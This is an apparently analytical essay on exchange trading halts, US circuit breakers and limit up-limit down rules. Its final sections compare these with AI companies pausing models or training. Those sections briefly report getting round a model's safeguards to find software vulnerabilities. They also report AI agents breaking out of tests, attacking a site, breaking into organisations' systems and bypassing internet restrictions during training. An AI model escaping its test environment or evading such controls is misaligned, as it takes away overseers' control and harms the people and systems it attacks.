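Trading elsewhere has also fallen during American halts. Clapham and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Fabozzi and Ma of dealers who traded NYSE-listed shares away from the exchange. When the NYSE halted a share, the dealers' volume fell, although the volatility of their prices rose. By contrast, volume on other venues rose significantly during the delayed openings that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied.

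| Stop | Usual length | Cause | Auction to wait for | Trading on other venues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xetra's volatility interruptions | About 2 minutes | Sharp price move | Yes | Fell 86% |
| Xetra's scheduled midday auctions | Brief | Timetable | Yes | Fell |
| Halts on EU primary markets | About 4 minutes at most venues | Sharp price move | Yes | Fell |
| Halts on EU satellites | About 4 minutes at most venues | Sharp price move | Yes, but a small one | Rose slightly |
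| NYSE delayed openings | Until the NYSE found a price | Order imbalance | Yes | Rose |
| NYSE outage, July 2015 | Over 3 hours | Software fault | No, the NYSE had cancelled all orders | Rose, replacing most of the lost volume |

The midday auctions are useful because they happen at a set time every day, whatever the news. Clapham had studied them earlier with Kai Zimmermann and found that trading on the other venues declined significantly during the auctions. Trading elsewhere can therefore fall without alarming news or a sharp price move, though these do seem to affect how much it falls. On days when many German shares had interruptions, the shift towards Xetra was smaller. Clapham and colleagues suggest that an event affecting the whole market is easier to judge than a sudden move in one share. A dealer can use other banks' shares to estimate what a halted bank is worth, but this doesn't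 help if only that bank's shares have moved.

The best-supported explanation is that trading elsewhere depends on the primary market's price. The ESMA comparison covers the same general kind of halt in the same months and countries, but a different venue stopped in each case, and trading elsewhere fell in one and rose in the other. Similarly, when price limits in Chicago restricted trading in index futures in October 1989, volume rose substantially on the NYSE, which had its own prices, according to a study by Moser cited in Subrahmanyam's review.

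But the comparison can't separate the effect of losing the reference price from the effect of the auction. A halt on the primary market takes away the reference price and leads to a large auction a few minutes later, while a halt on a satellite does little of either. The ESMA study suggests that the auction has some effect of its own. In shares that traded mostly on one venue, satellite spreads widened only a little during a primary market's halt, yet trading on the satellites still fell markedly, even though customers could have traded there at close to the usual cost. They may have been waiting for the auction, or they may not have trusted any price until they had seen the new one.

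Liquidity suppliers also tend to sit out a halt, even when they could prepare for the reopening. *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (2014) examines October 27, 1997, when circuit breakers stopped the whole NYSE for the first time. Traders who normally placed limit orders mostly stayed inactive or withdrew orders during the halt. They had no rival venue to choose, so the episode isn't evidence about migration, but it does show that a pause doesn't necessarily bring in new buyers.

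The NYSE's delayed openings are the hardest case for this account. Other venues had no current NYSE price, and an auction was coming, so trading on them should have fallen. The length of the wait may explain why it didn't. Xetra's customers know that an interruption will normally last no more than two and a half minutes, and waiting saves them a good deal on the spread. Traders facing a delayed opening have no assurance that it will be short. If the wait is long or open-ended, more people will pay to trade immediately, and enough of them would give market makers a reason to return. The comparison may also differ, because before the NYSE opens, other venues have no NYSE trading from that morning to rely on, and people who trade at that hour are used to trading without it.

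No one has properly tested whether the length of a halt affects trading elsewhere. The ESMA data could have been used to test this, since halts at Borsa Italiana alone ranged from 5 to 50 minutes, but Guillaumie and colleagues treated all halts as equivalent. If length matters, trading on the satellite venues should have picked up during the longest halts.

The primary market's size may matter as well. Xetra handled between 61% and 69% of trading in DAX shares during the period of the German study, while the NYSE handled only about a quarter of trading in its own listings by late 2009. When most trading takes place elsewhere, the other venues have enough orders to produce a dependable price without the primary market, so the effect of losing it is closer to that of losing a satellite market. Both European papers warn that their results may not last if primary markets lose their lead over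 prices, but neither could observe this because Xetra remained dominant throughout. The idea that size matters fits the American outage of 2015 well, but it is still conjecture.

Differences in regulation are a popular explanation with little direct evidence. Most American brokers have shared price feeds and, partly because of Rule 611, connections to every exchange, though the rule doesn't require them to send an order anywhere. When Clapham and Guillaumie gathered their data, the EU had no equivalent of Rule 611 and no official feed combining prices from all venues. European traders may have relied more on the primary market for this reason. However, all the halts in both studies happened under broadly the same European rules, so the studies can't show what difference other rules would make.

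A lack of connections can't explain the German result. The three open venues normally handled about a third of the trading in DAX shares, so plenty of firms had working links to them. Those firms stopped using the links for two minutes, then resumed. A shared price feed might help more than extra links because it would make it easier to see that a satellite venue still has reasonable quotes, but it can't replace quotes that market makers have withdrawn.

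Outages of European exchanges could help separate these explanations. In October 2020, a technical fault stopped trading for about three hours on Euronext, the primary market for French, Dutch and Belgian shares, among others. An outage removes the primary market's price, as a volatility interruption does, but it is unrelated to company news and is not followed by an auction within minutes. If trading on rival venues fell heavily and stayed low for hours, short halts and imminent auctions could not be the main reason. Dependence on the primary market's price would be the obvious remaining explanation. Guillaumie and colleagues exclude outages, which they classify as "technical halts", and Clapham and colleagues cover only volatility interruptions.

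European rules have dealt more with halts than with moving orders to other venues. MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading venues, requires them to be able to halt or restrict trading after a significant price move. They must also be able to notify regulators, who can then coordinate a response across the market. In April 2017, ESMA issued guidelines on how venues should set their circuit breakers, but venues kept a lot of freedom over thresholds and durations. In 2023, it asked national regulators to make sure that venues tell traders promptly what has happened during an outage. Better information about how long a stop will last would help traders decide whether to wait, but it would not give other venues a reference price.

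## Rules that stop every venue at once

American rules now halt trading in a share on every venue at once when its price moves too fast. The rules developed in stages after the crash of 1987 and apply mainly during regular trading hours. The evidence that they calm markets is weaker than the argument for them.

### From joint breakers to price bands

From October 1988, American share trading had to stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, and for two hours if it fell 400. The futures exchanges agreed to stop index futures at the same time. Before that, the markets could halt separately, as on October 20, 1987, when Chicago suspended its futures while New York kept trading. *Harmonized circuit breakers* (Subrahmanyam, 2012) cites a study by Santoni and Liu, using data to 1991, which found that the joint breakers had no significant effect on day-to-day volatility. The test was weak because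 the share-market breakers never went off in those years.

A threshold set in points becomes tighter as the index rises. In 1988, 250 points was about 12% of the Dow. By October 1997 the first threshold was 350 points, but the Dow had more than tripled, so a fall of 4.5% was enough to stop the market. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year.

The new thresholds did not stop trading during the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, because they required a 10% fall in the Dow and the index did not quite reach it. Under the timetable Subrahmanyam describes, even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m. and prices collapsed at about 2:45.

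In June 2010 the exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares. If a large company's share moved 10% within five minutes, its listing exchange paused trading in it for five minutes and all the other venues had to do the same. The exchanges later added smaller companies, with thresholds of 30% for most shares and 50% for those priced under a dollar.

These pauses reacted to trades, so a bad trade had to happen before trading stopped. The first pause, on June 16, 2010, halted trading in the Washington Post Company's shares after mistaken trades at about double the going price. The exchanges cancelled those trades, but the mistake had already stopped trading in the shares on every venue.

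The limit up-limit down plan replaced the single-share pauses. It forbids trades outside a moving band of prices and pauses a share only if the market gets stuck at the edge of the band. The exchanges filed the plan in April 2011, the SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012, and it started with the larger shares on April 8, 2013. The SEC made it permanent in 2019.

The market-wide breakers changed on the same day in 2013. They now follow the S&P 500, which covers far more companies than the Dow, and compare it with the previous day's close:

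| In force from | Index | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 points: 1 hour | 400 points: 2 hours | – |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%: up to 1 hour | 20%: 1 or 2 hours, or the rest of the day | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2013 | S&P 500 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

The first two levels of the US market-wide circuit breaker do not stop trading after 3:25 p.m. A halt covers shares, stock options and index futures. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th.

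### One limit up-limit down event

The plan starts from a reference price, normally the average price of trades in the share over the past five minutes. The band around it is 5% either way for the larger companies and many exchange-traded funds, and 10% for most other shares. Shares at $3 or less have wider bands, and some bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), by the body of exchanges that runs the plan, gives the example of a large company with a reference price of $25.00 and therefore a band from $23.75 to $26.25. The table continues that example with invented times and prices:

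| Time | Best bid | Best offer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | $24.98 | $25.00 | Ordinary trading |
| 10:00:20 | $23.80 | $23.82 | Ordinary trading, after a very fast fall |
| 10:00:25 | $23.50 | $23.75 | The offer reaches the lower band and a limit state begins |
| 10:00:40 | $23.50 | $23.75 | Sellers are still waiting at $23.75, so the share pauses |
| 10:05:40 | – | – | The listing exchange's auction reopens the share at $23.00 |
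| 10:05:41 | $22.98 | $23.02 | Ordinary trading, with a new band from $21.85 to $24.15 |

During the limit state, sellers are offering shares at $23.75, the lowest legal price, and nobody will pay it. The buyers at $23.50 cannot trade, because no venue may trade below $23.75. If buyers take all the shares on offer within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel their orders in that time, the limit state ends without a pause.

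Otherwise the share pauses for at least five minutes while the listing exchange collects orders for an auction. In this example the first auction cannot reopen it below $22.56, which is 5% below the lower edge of the old band. If too many sellers remain at that price, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and allows a lower price.

The band limits how fast a price can fall more than how far. If a share falls by 1% a minute, its average over the past five minutes is only about 2.5% above the current price, so the price doesn't reach the lower band. The share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a trading pause.

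Most limit states end without a trading pause. The LULD Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about one pause for every nine limit states. There were 43 pauses on an average day, mostly in smaller companies. The thousand or so largest companies together had roughly one pause every two or three days.

### Who gives the order

Two data processors, one operated by an NYSE affiliate and one by Nasdaq, run the shared price feeds and calculate and send out the bands. If a share is still in a limit state after 15 seconds, its listing exchange must declare the pause. The exchange then tells the processor, which puts a halt message on the feed that every venue receives.

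The SEC has approved the plan, and its regulations require each exchange to comply with it and enforce it on the exchange's members. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, is also a party, so the plan covers dealers and off-exchange systems too. As with Rule 611, each venue must keep written procedures reasonably designed to prevent forbidden trades. Exchanges also write halt rules into their own rulebooks. In one SEC notice, an exchange proposes a separate rule on trading halts and takes definitions from the plan governing one of the shared feeds.

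The other venues also wait for the listing exchange to reopen the share. At first they could resume after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not, but the exchanges removed that option after the disorder of August 2015. The other venues do not have to wait if the listing exchange's own systems have failed.

### Why the NYSE gave up its slowdowns

The NYSE's liquidity replenishment points (LRPs) lasted nearly three years after the Flash Crash. When the SEC approved limit up-limit down, it said it expected exchanges to drop their own volatility mechanisms, because running both could be needlessly complex. The NYSE objected but complied. It withdrew LRPs for the larger shares from April 8, 2013, the day limit up-limit down began, and said it would withdraw them for the rest as the plan reached them (SEC 2013).

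The NYSE argued that nobody had shown that the two systems would conflict, and that the pilot was a good chance to test them side by side. LRPs usually had narrower limits, so they would have acted first. The exchange also objected to forcing all markets "into a single mold", quoting a 1975 congressional report.

The NYSE argued that LRPs would not interfere with the plan, because its quote was not protected during an LRP and trading could continue on other venues. That continued trading is also the main objection to LRPs, because it let sellers bypass the NYSE's remaining buyers in May 2010. The exchange's request for a proper test was still reasonable, since the SEC had cited only potential complexity, not measured harm.

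By February 24, 2014, the plan covered all ordinary shares, and LRPs remained only for rights and warrants, which let holders buy shares at a set price. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2015) records that the NYSE decided to abolish the remaining LRPs too.

The NYSE replaced them with a price limit on each order. If the best bid on any venue is $24.95, a market order to sell can execute down to $22.45, 10% lower. The exchange cancels whatever is left rather than sending it to another venue at a lower price. This limit needs no coordination with other venues because it restricts only one order while the market stays open.

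### The case for stopping everyone

If trading stops on every venue at once, sell orders can't move to a venue with few buyers. In the earlier hypothetical LRP example, a 5% band around $40.00 would have prohibited the sales at $37.50, $34.00 and one cent on every venue. Without the LRP, the orders would also have reached the NYSE's buyers at $38.90.

A joint stop also puts the waiting orders in one place. Sellers cannot trade elsewhere, so buyers know where to find them, and the auction is more likely to produce a price that lasts. Subrahmanyam adds that a halt gives investors who trade with borrowed money time to find cash before their brokers sell their shares. He also thinks halts protect confidence by preventing trades that exchanges would later have to cancel.

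The German and EU-wide studies weaken this case, at least for markets with one dominant exchange. When Xetra stopped, trading on its rivals nearly stopped too, although they were open and had not been ordered to halt, so a joint halt would have done little good or harm.

No US exchange has most of the trading in its own listings. During the NYSE outage of July 2015, other venues replaced most of the lost volume. If a halt applied only to the listing exchange, far more trading would therefore probably move to other venues in New York than in Frankfurt, so coordinating halts across venues matters more in the United States.

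Direct evidence that the American rules work is limited. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), a letter on behalf of all the exchanges in the plan, says that studies from the pilot years, some by SEC economists and others by the exchanges, showed that the plan dampened volatility. But a price band that forbids trades at extreme prices will reduce measured volatility almost by definition, whether or not those prices were wrong. Subrahmanyam, writing before the plan began, reviewed the older research and found no solid evidence that circuit breakers in general raise or lower volatility.

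### The case against

A joint halt leaves no live price on any venue. Trades on other venues helped the NYSE find a price during its delayed openings, but a joint halt stops those trades too. The listing exchange can keep publishing the price its auction would produce if it were held at that moment, but traders can cancel their orders before the auction, so this price is a weaker guide than a completed trade.

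A joint halt also prevents anyone who holds the share from selling it. If only one exchange stopped, a market maker that had just bought 10,000 shares could sell them on another venue, at a cost. In a joint halt it can hedge only with an index future or a competitor's shares, which may not move with the halted company at all. A market maker that sees the price nearing the band therefore has a reason to stop quoting, which would bring the halt closer. Investors also have a reason to trade before the halt, because no other venue will be open to them during it. The evidence that this behaviour pulls the price toward the band, known as the magnet effect, is mixed.

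An error in the shared price bands also affects every venue. On June 3, 2024, a fault at the processor for NYSE-listed shares, apparently in newly installed software, produced wrong bands, which paused trading in about 40 shares and funds on every venue. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, which had been trading above $600,000, appeared to change hands at $185.10 and did not reopen for nearly two hours. The NYSE later cancelled the mistaken trades. The processor recovered by switching to a backup site that still ran the older software.

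During the July 2015 outage, customers moved to other exchanges because the fault was inside only one. They couldn't do that in 2024, when the fault was in a system that all the exchanges share. The bands also failed to stop a sale of Berkshire at $185.10, the kind of trade they mainly exist to prevent.

False alarms this large are rare, and 40 securities is a small part of the market. Deliberate halts can also do harm. On August 24, 2015, most of them probably delayed the correction of bad opening prices.

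### What still escapes in 2026

Limit up-limit down and the market-wide circuit breakers for shares apply only in regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. But American shares trade on exchanges from 4:00 a.m. to 8:00 p.m., and four off-exchange systems trade them through the night. Overnight trading makes up 0.9% of all share volume and grew 359% in a year, according to SEC staff figures in Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026).

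Several exchanges are due to begin overnight trading, from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., on December 6, 2026. The processors, which the SEC says have until now run only from 4:00 a.m. to 8:00 p.m., will extend their hours to give the new session a shared feed. In August the SEC approved price bands for the session in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The bands will apply to every venue open during those hours, including the off-exchange systems.

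The night bands are much looser than the daytime ones, and they do not move. They are based on the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade by 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of these two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and falls to $46 by 7:45, it can trade overnight anywhere from $36.80 to $60.

For shares that closed at $1 or more, each band must also be at least $3 away from its reference price. A $10 share can trade from $7 to $13, and a $2 share has no lower limit. One partial safeguard is that Nasdaq and NYSE Arca will generally execute only limit orders at night, according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). A careless market order therefore can't keep filling at worse prices down to the lowest bid.

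Trading in a share will not pause automatically when it reaches a night band. If orders keep arriving outside the band, the listing exchange may declare a halt, which lasts until the session ends at 4:00 a.m. The exchanges call these rules temporary and, once they have data, expect to propose bands that move, more like the daytime system.

No price bands will apply from 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. or from 4:00 to 8:00 p.m., although bands will cover the quieter hours of the night. The exchanges left the morning without bands because many companies publish results then, and they did not want bands based on the previous day's prices to hold back a justified move. But a share can also fall a long way on little trading during these morning and evening hours. A coordinated stop is still possible because an exchange can halt a share for company news, but someone has to decide to call it.

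Traders can also use derivatives to keep trading during a pause. The plan does not apply to options, though options exchanges normally stop trading under their own rules when the underlying share pauses. A pause in one share does not stop index futures. NDTV Profit's *NYSE Becomes Second Major Exchange To Extend Option-Trading Hours* (2026) mentions the spread of perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that trade around the clock. Some venues beyond the reach of American regulators offer them on American shares, and these venues are not bound by halt messages.

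A five-minute pause gives most sellers little reason to trade a substitute on another venue. They would need to have an account there already and accept a price that may come from the halted share itself, and they would still own the shares afterwards. An overnight halt could last up to seven hours, which would give a seller who has just read bad news a much better reason to do so.

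## When one AI provider pauses alone

An AI company that pauses alone is roughly like an exchange that halts while its rivals stay open. How much business moves to rivals depends on what the company stops. If it suspends a running service, customers can send their requests to another company's model within seconds. If it withholds a new model, customers keep the one they have, and some buy a rival's newer model over the following weeks. If it pauses training, customers have nothing to move, but rivals that keep training gain ground. Public data on switching covers mainly suspended services, and even that data is poor.

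Trading on European satellite markets nearly stopped during halts on the primary market, probably because dealers there relied on the primary market's price. A rival's AI model can answer questions without any input from the suspended one, which makes users more likely than share traders to switch.

### How a request finds another model

A business usually reaches an AI model through an API, a connection that lets its software send text to the model and get an answer back. It can add a router that directs these requests among models, as an order router directs share orders among exchanges. The business lists models in order of preference, and if the first returns an error or takes too long, the router sends the same text to the second. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter as the leading service of this kind. OpenRouter offers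 hundreds of models and lets customers name fallbacks in advance.

Willison (2026), who writes a blog about AI, had a script greeting Claude Fable 5 about once a minute on the evening that Anthropic switched the model off. At 6:57 p.m. the model returned the greeting. At 6:59 he got an error message within about a second, with an instruction to use an older Claude model. A router could have sent his greeting to that model, or to another company, almost immediately.

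Moving a request to another AI provider is in one way easier than moving an order to buy shares to another exchange. Nothing stays open at the old provider, so a customer who sends the same question to both will at worst pay for two answers. An AI agent halfway through a long task is an exception, because it may have to start again or risk repeating something it has already done.

The router's options depend on why a model is unavailable. Several cloud companies sell access to Claude, so if Anthropic's own servers break down, a request can go to the same model on Amazon's servers. If Anthropic suspends a model everywhere, the customer has to choose a different one. Nobody can suspend an open-weight model this way, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work and anyone with enough computers can run a copy.

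### What holds requests back

Many businesses can't switch providers freely. A company may have a contract with only one provider, or its lawyers may have approved only one to handle customers' records. It may have fine-tuned a model (trained it further on the company's own examples), and a fine-tuned closed model usually stays with the provider. Even a company with none of these ties has often spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model.

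Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use. These figures seem to suggest that few firms could switch quickly, although a fallback that runs only during failures would hardly show up in monthly usage. The firm-level data also came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which then sold mainly OpenAI's models, so they exclude what those firms bought elsewhere.

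The web traffic firm Similarweb found in 2025 that 82.2% of ChatGPT's users visited no other AI site, compared with 18% of Claude's, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini just saw a 46% spike in traffic*. Most Claude users therefore already visited another AI site they could use if Claude paused. ChatGPT users could open a rival's website in a minute, but many would be doing so for the first time.

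Rivals also need enough computing power to handle the extra work. ChatGPT had 5.9 billion visits in September 2025, and Google's Gemini had 1.1 billion. Moving a tenth of ChatGPT's visits to Gemini would have raised Gemini's traffic by more than half. Stock exchanges keep plenty of spare capacity for busy days, but AI companies have often run short. In April, Fortune (2026) reported outages and peak-hour usage caps at Anthropic, along with speculation that the company lacked computing power.

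Claude's website and app failed in March after an influx of new users, including people moving from ChatGPT. Claude had risen to the top of Apple's US app chart after a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic blamed "unprecedented demand", according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. *Claude surge triggers widespread outage amid Washington tensions* reports that the company attributed the failure to capacity. Business connections mostly kept working. The outage shows that users can move in large enough numbers to overwhelm the provider they move to, although it wasn't leakage from a pause, because ChatGPT had not stopped.

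### Outages tell us little so far

Outages ought to provide the best evidence, as they did for stock exchanges. Ookla, which collects user complaints, counted 51 days of heavy disruption across six AI and cloud services in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier, as IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports. But complaints don't show which services users switched to, if any. There appear to be no public figures comparing rivals' traffic during a ChatGPT or Claude outage with their expected traffic without the outage, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a migration rate.

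Overlapping outages are poor evidence that users move to other AI providers when one fails. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* describes a morning when Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, failed within minutes of each other shortly after 9:25. ChatGPT followed at 10:43. The delay of more than an hour is consistent with Claude's users overloading ChatGPT, but Claude and Grok failed so close together that a similar overload is a less likely explanation for them. A shared supplier could also have affected all three. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, found no verified evidence that traffic leaving Claude had caused a ChatGPT failure.

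### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The longest interruption on record at a leading provider began on June 12, 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

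The government ordered this stop, but it affected customers the same way a voluntary pause would have. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that all its other models would keep running.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, gives the only detailed estimate of where users went. It adds up daily traffic on OpenRouter. The table combines its figures for some developers. Providers measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words.

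| Share of OpenRouter traffic | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai, a Chinese developer | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Total traffic, trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The post's daily figures cast doubt on its conclusion that Z.ai's model GLM took most of the traffic Anthropic lost. For three days after the suspension, GLM handled 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, down from its usual 63 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but traffic was also low on Monday. It jumped only on June 16, when a new version, GLM-5.2, appeared on OpenRouter. A good, cheap new model would have gained users that week whether or not Fable 5 was available.

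In the table, the five Chinese developers together had about two-thirds of the traffic throughout June, so Z.ai seems to have taken most of its gains from other Chinese companies. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter more than doubled from the end of May to the end of June, and cites both price and the restrictions as reasons. Price clearly mattered. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its work to Chinese models because of rising fees and said this and other steps had nearly halved its AI bill. Chinese models also held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week the suspension began, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

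The numbers are rough. At 63 billion tokens a day, GLM should have had nearly 2% of traffic in the first week, not zero. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly engineers who can switch models easily, so they probably switched more than other users did.

Between the second and fourth weeks, Anthropic's traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens and everyone else's rose by 3.4 trillion. Dividing the increase by the fall would give an absurd migration rate of more than ten, because most of the increase must have come from ordinary growth and the arrival of GLM-5.2. A better estimate compares Anthropic's traffic in the last week with what it would have had at its earlier share of the larger total. At the 19.1% share it had before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic would have had about 0.5 trillion more tokens, and at 20.7% it would have had 1 trillion more. The higher figure is only 3% of OpenRouter's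 traffic. Neither figure is a migration rate, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and nobody knows how much customers would have used it by late June.

Many Fable 5 users probably went back to an older Claude model. The error message directed them to one, and Anthropic's traffic during the suspension stayed at 5.6 trillion tokens a week, well above the 4.6 trillion before the launch. Demirer and colleagues had found customers moving the other way when Anthropic released new models in its mid-sized Sonnet line. The new models took customers mainly from older Sonnets, not from other companies. The older models were not always an adequate substitute for Fable 5. *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an article on the technology site ServeTheHome, describes a project by one of the site's writers as "stopped in its tracks" because the older models were much less accurate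 at it.

Some customers may have left later. In July, Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long Fable 5 would stay available on ordinary subscriptions. By then Anthropic was limiting access for commercial reasons, so the suspension can't fully explain any such losses. Firms seem to be slowly widening their options. In a survey of payments reported in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), the share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms offering open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

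### Weighing requests by risk

A migration rate counts requests, but safety depends more on how dangerous each request is on the model that finally answers it. Suppose a provider suspends a model that would have handled 1,000 requests in the next hour. The table sets the average risk of a request to that model at 1.

| Where the requests go | Requests | Risk per request | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
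| The provider's older model | 400 | 0.2 | 80 |
| A rival's equally capable model | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| An open-weight model without safeguards | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Nowhere | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | – | 580 |

The stop covers one model, so the older model counts as somewhere else, and the migration rate m is 800 / 1,000 = 0.8. The average risk r of a request that moved is 580 / 800 = 0.725. The risk left after the suspension, as a fraction of the original, is

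m × r = 0.8 × 0.725 = 0.58

The suspension has removed 42% of the risk, although only 20% of the requests disappeared. But if the rival had weak safeguards and its risk per request were 3, the total risk would be 1,180, and it would have been safer to keep the original model running. A suspension reduces risk only if r is less than 1/m, which is 1.25 here.

Averages also don't show which users move. If nearly all the danger comes from ten attackers among the thousand requests, the risk depends mostly on where those ten go. An attacker has a stronger reason to look for another model than someone who wanted help with an email.

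The Fable 5 case shows how much r depends on the danger in question. Anthropic tested other models on the task that had worried the government. All of them could write the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small, cheap Haiku 4.5. For that task, r was close to 1, and the suspension removed little except the requests people gave up on. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, so others could check. For the more advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic claimed only Mythos 5 had, r would have been far lower.

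### What open-weight models can replace

Users can keep running open-weight models whatever the companies do, so these models set the minimum capability that remains available. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek estimated its lag at three to six months. Gordon rated DeepSeek's latest model as roughly level with models Anthropic and OpenAI released in February and March.

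When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, anyone could still run a model about as good as the best of mid-February, and at a much lower price. DeepSeek's model cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

For most work, a lag of four months hardly matters. Demirer and colleagues found that even at the 90th percentile of use, people chose models well below the best available. The lag matters most for the hardest tasks, which may include the most dangerous ones. The four-month figure is an average over many tests, so open-weight models could be closer to the frontier or further from it in a particular skill such as hacking. It also doesn't cover closed rivals, which may be only weeks behind the company that pauses, or ahead of it.

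### Withholding a new model

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of September, stayed on sale, so customers kept the access they already had.

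Leakage is harder to measure here than in an outage because a model that never went on sale has no earlier traffic to serve as a baseline. The activity that leaks is the use of abilities the withheld model would have had and the older one lacks. Customers who wanted those abilities could wait or buy from a rival that had them. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, at first with restricted access. Companies prepare such launches for months, so neither was a response to OpenAI's decision, but both gave its customers alternatives to consider.

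Customers will switch AI providers for a better offer. From July 27 to August 14, OpenAI cut the price of two of its GPT-5.6 models, and on OpenRouter daily use of one rose 5.6-fold and of the other 13.8-fold. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that most of the share these models gained came from other labs, not from OpenAI's other models. Nearly a third of the users who tried them kept using them. Customers who switch during a pause may behave differently, because a price cut probably attracts the people who care most about price. But if rivals keep a similar fraction of the customers they gain during a pause, the company that paused will still be losing business to them after it resumes.

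### Pausing training

A training pause leaks through time. Suppose the leading company is L months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for P months, while the rival continues at its old pace. The most advanced AI in the world then arrives later than it otherwise would have, by

delay = P or L, whichever is smaller

If a leader three months ahead pauses for two weeks, it delays the frontier by two weeks. It loses some of its lead, but none of the pause leaks. If it pauses for four months, its rival catches up after three and then advances the frontier itself. The frontier is delayed by only three months, so a quarter of the pause leaks. With a one-month lead, three-quarters of the same pause would leak. A company in second place that pauses alone does not delay the frontier at all.

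The same calculation gives a rough limit for a pause that every closed developer joins but open-weight developers do not. If open-weight developers are four months behind, the pause would delay the frontier by about four months, however long it lasted. That may be too pessimistic if followers depend on copying the leader, because they would slow down once there was nothing new to copy. Over months, they would come to resemble the satellite markets that depended on the primary market's price. American companies accuse Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, and in June Anthropic complained to US senators about a very large case that it blamed on Alibaba.

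The pauses of August 2026 were short. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this training, a model attempts tasks and adjusts according to a score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

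Each company probably paused because of its own incidents, although this looks like one following the other. A month earlier, Anthropic had revealed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Two exchanges may similarly halt the same share because of the same news. The restrictions in June also had a common cause. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that while Fable 5 was unavailable, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A pause by a company that had suffered no incident of its own would be better evidence that one company was following another.

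OpenAI made a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access on September 20 and queried an outside chatbot. The company paused all other training of its most capable models, and their use with tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. By October 7 no rival appeared to have stopped training in response.

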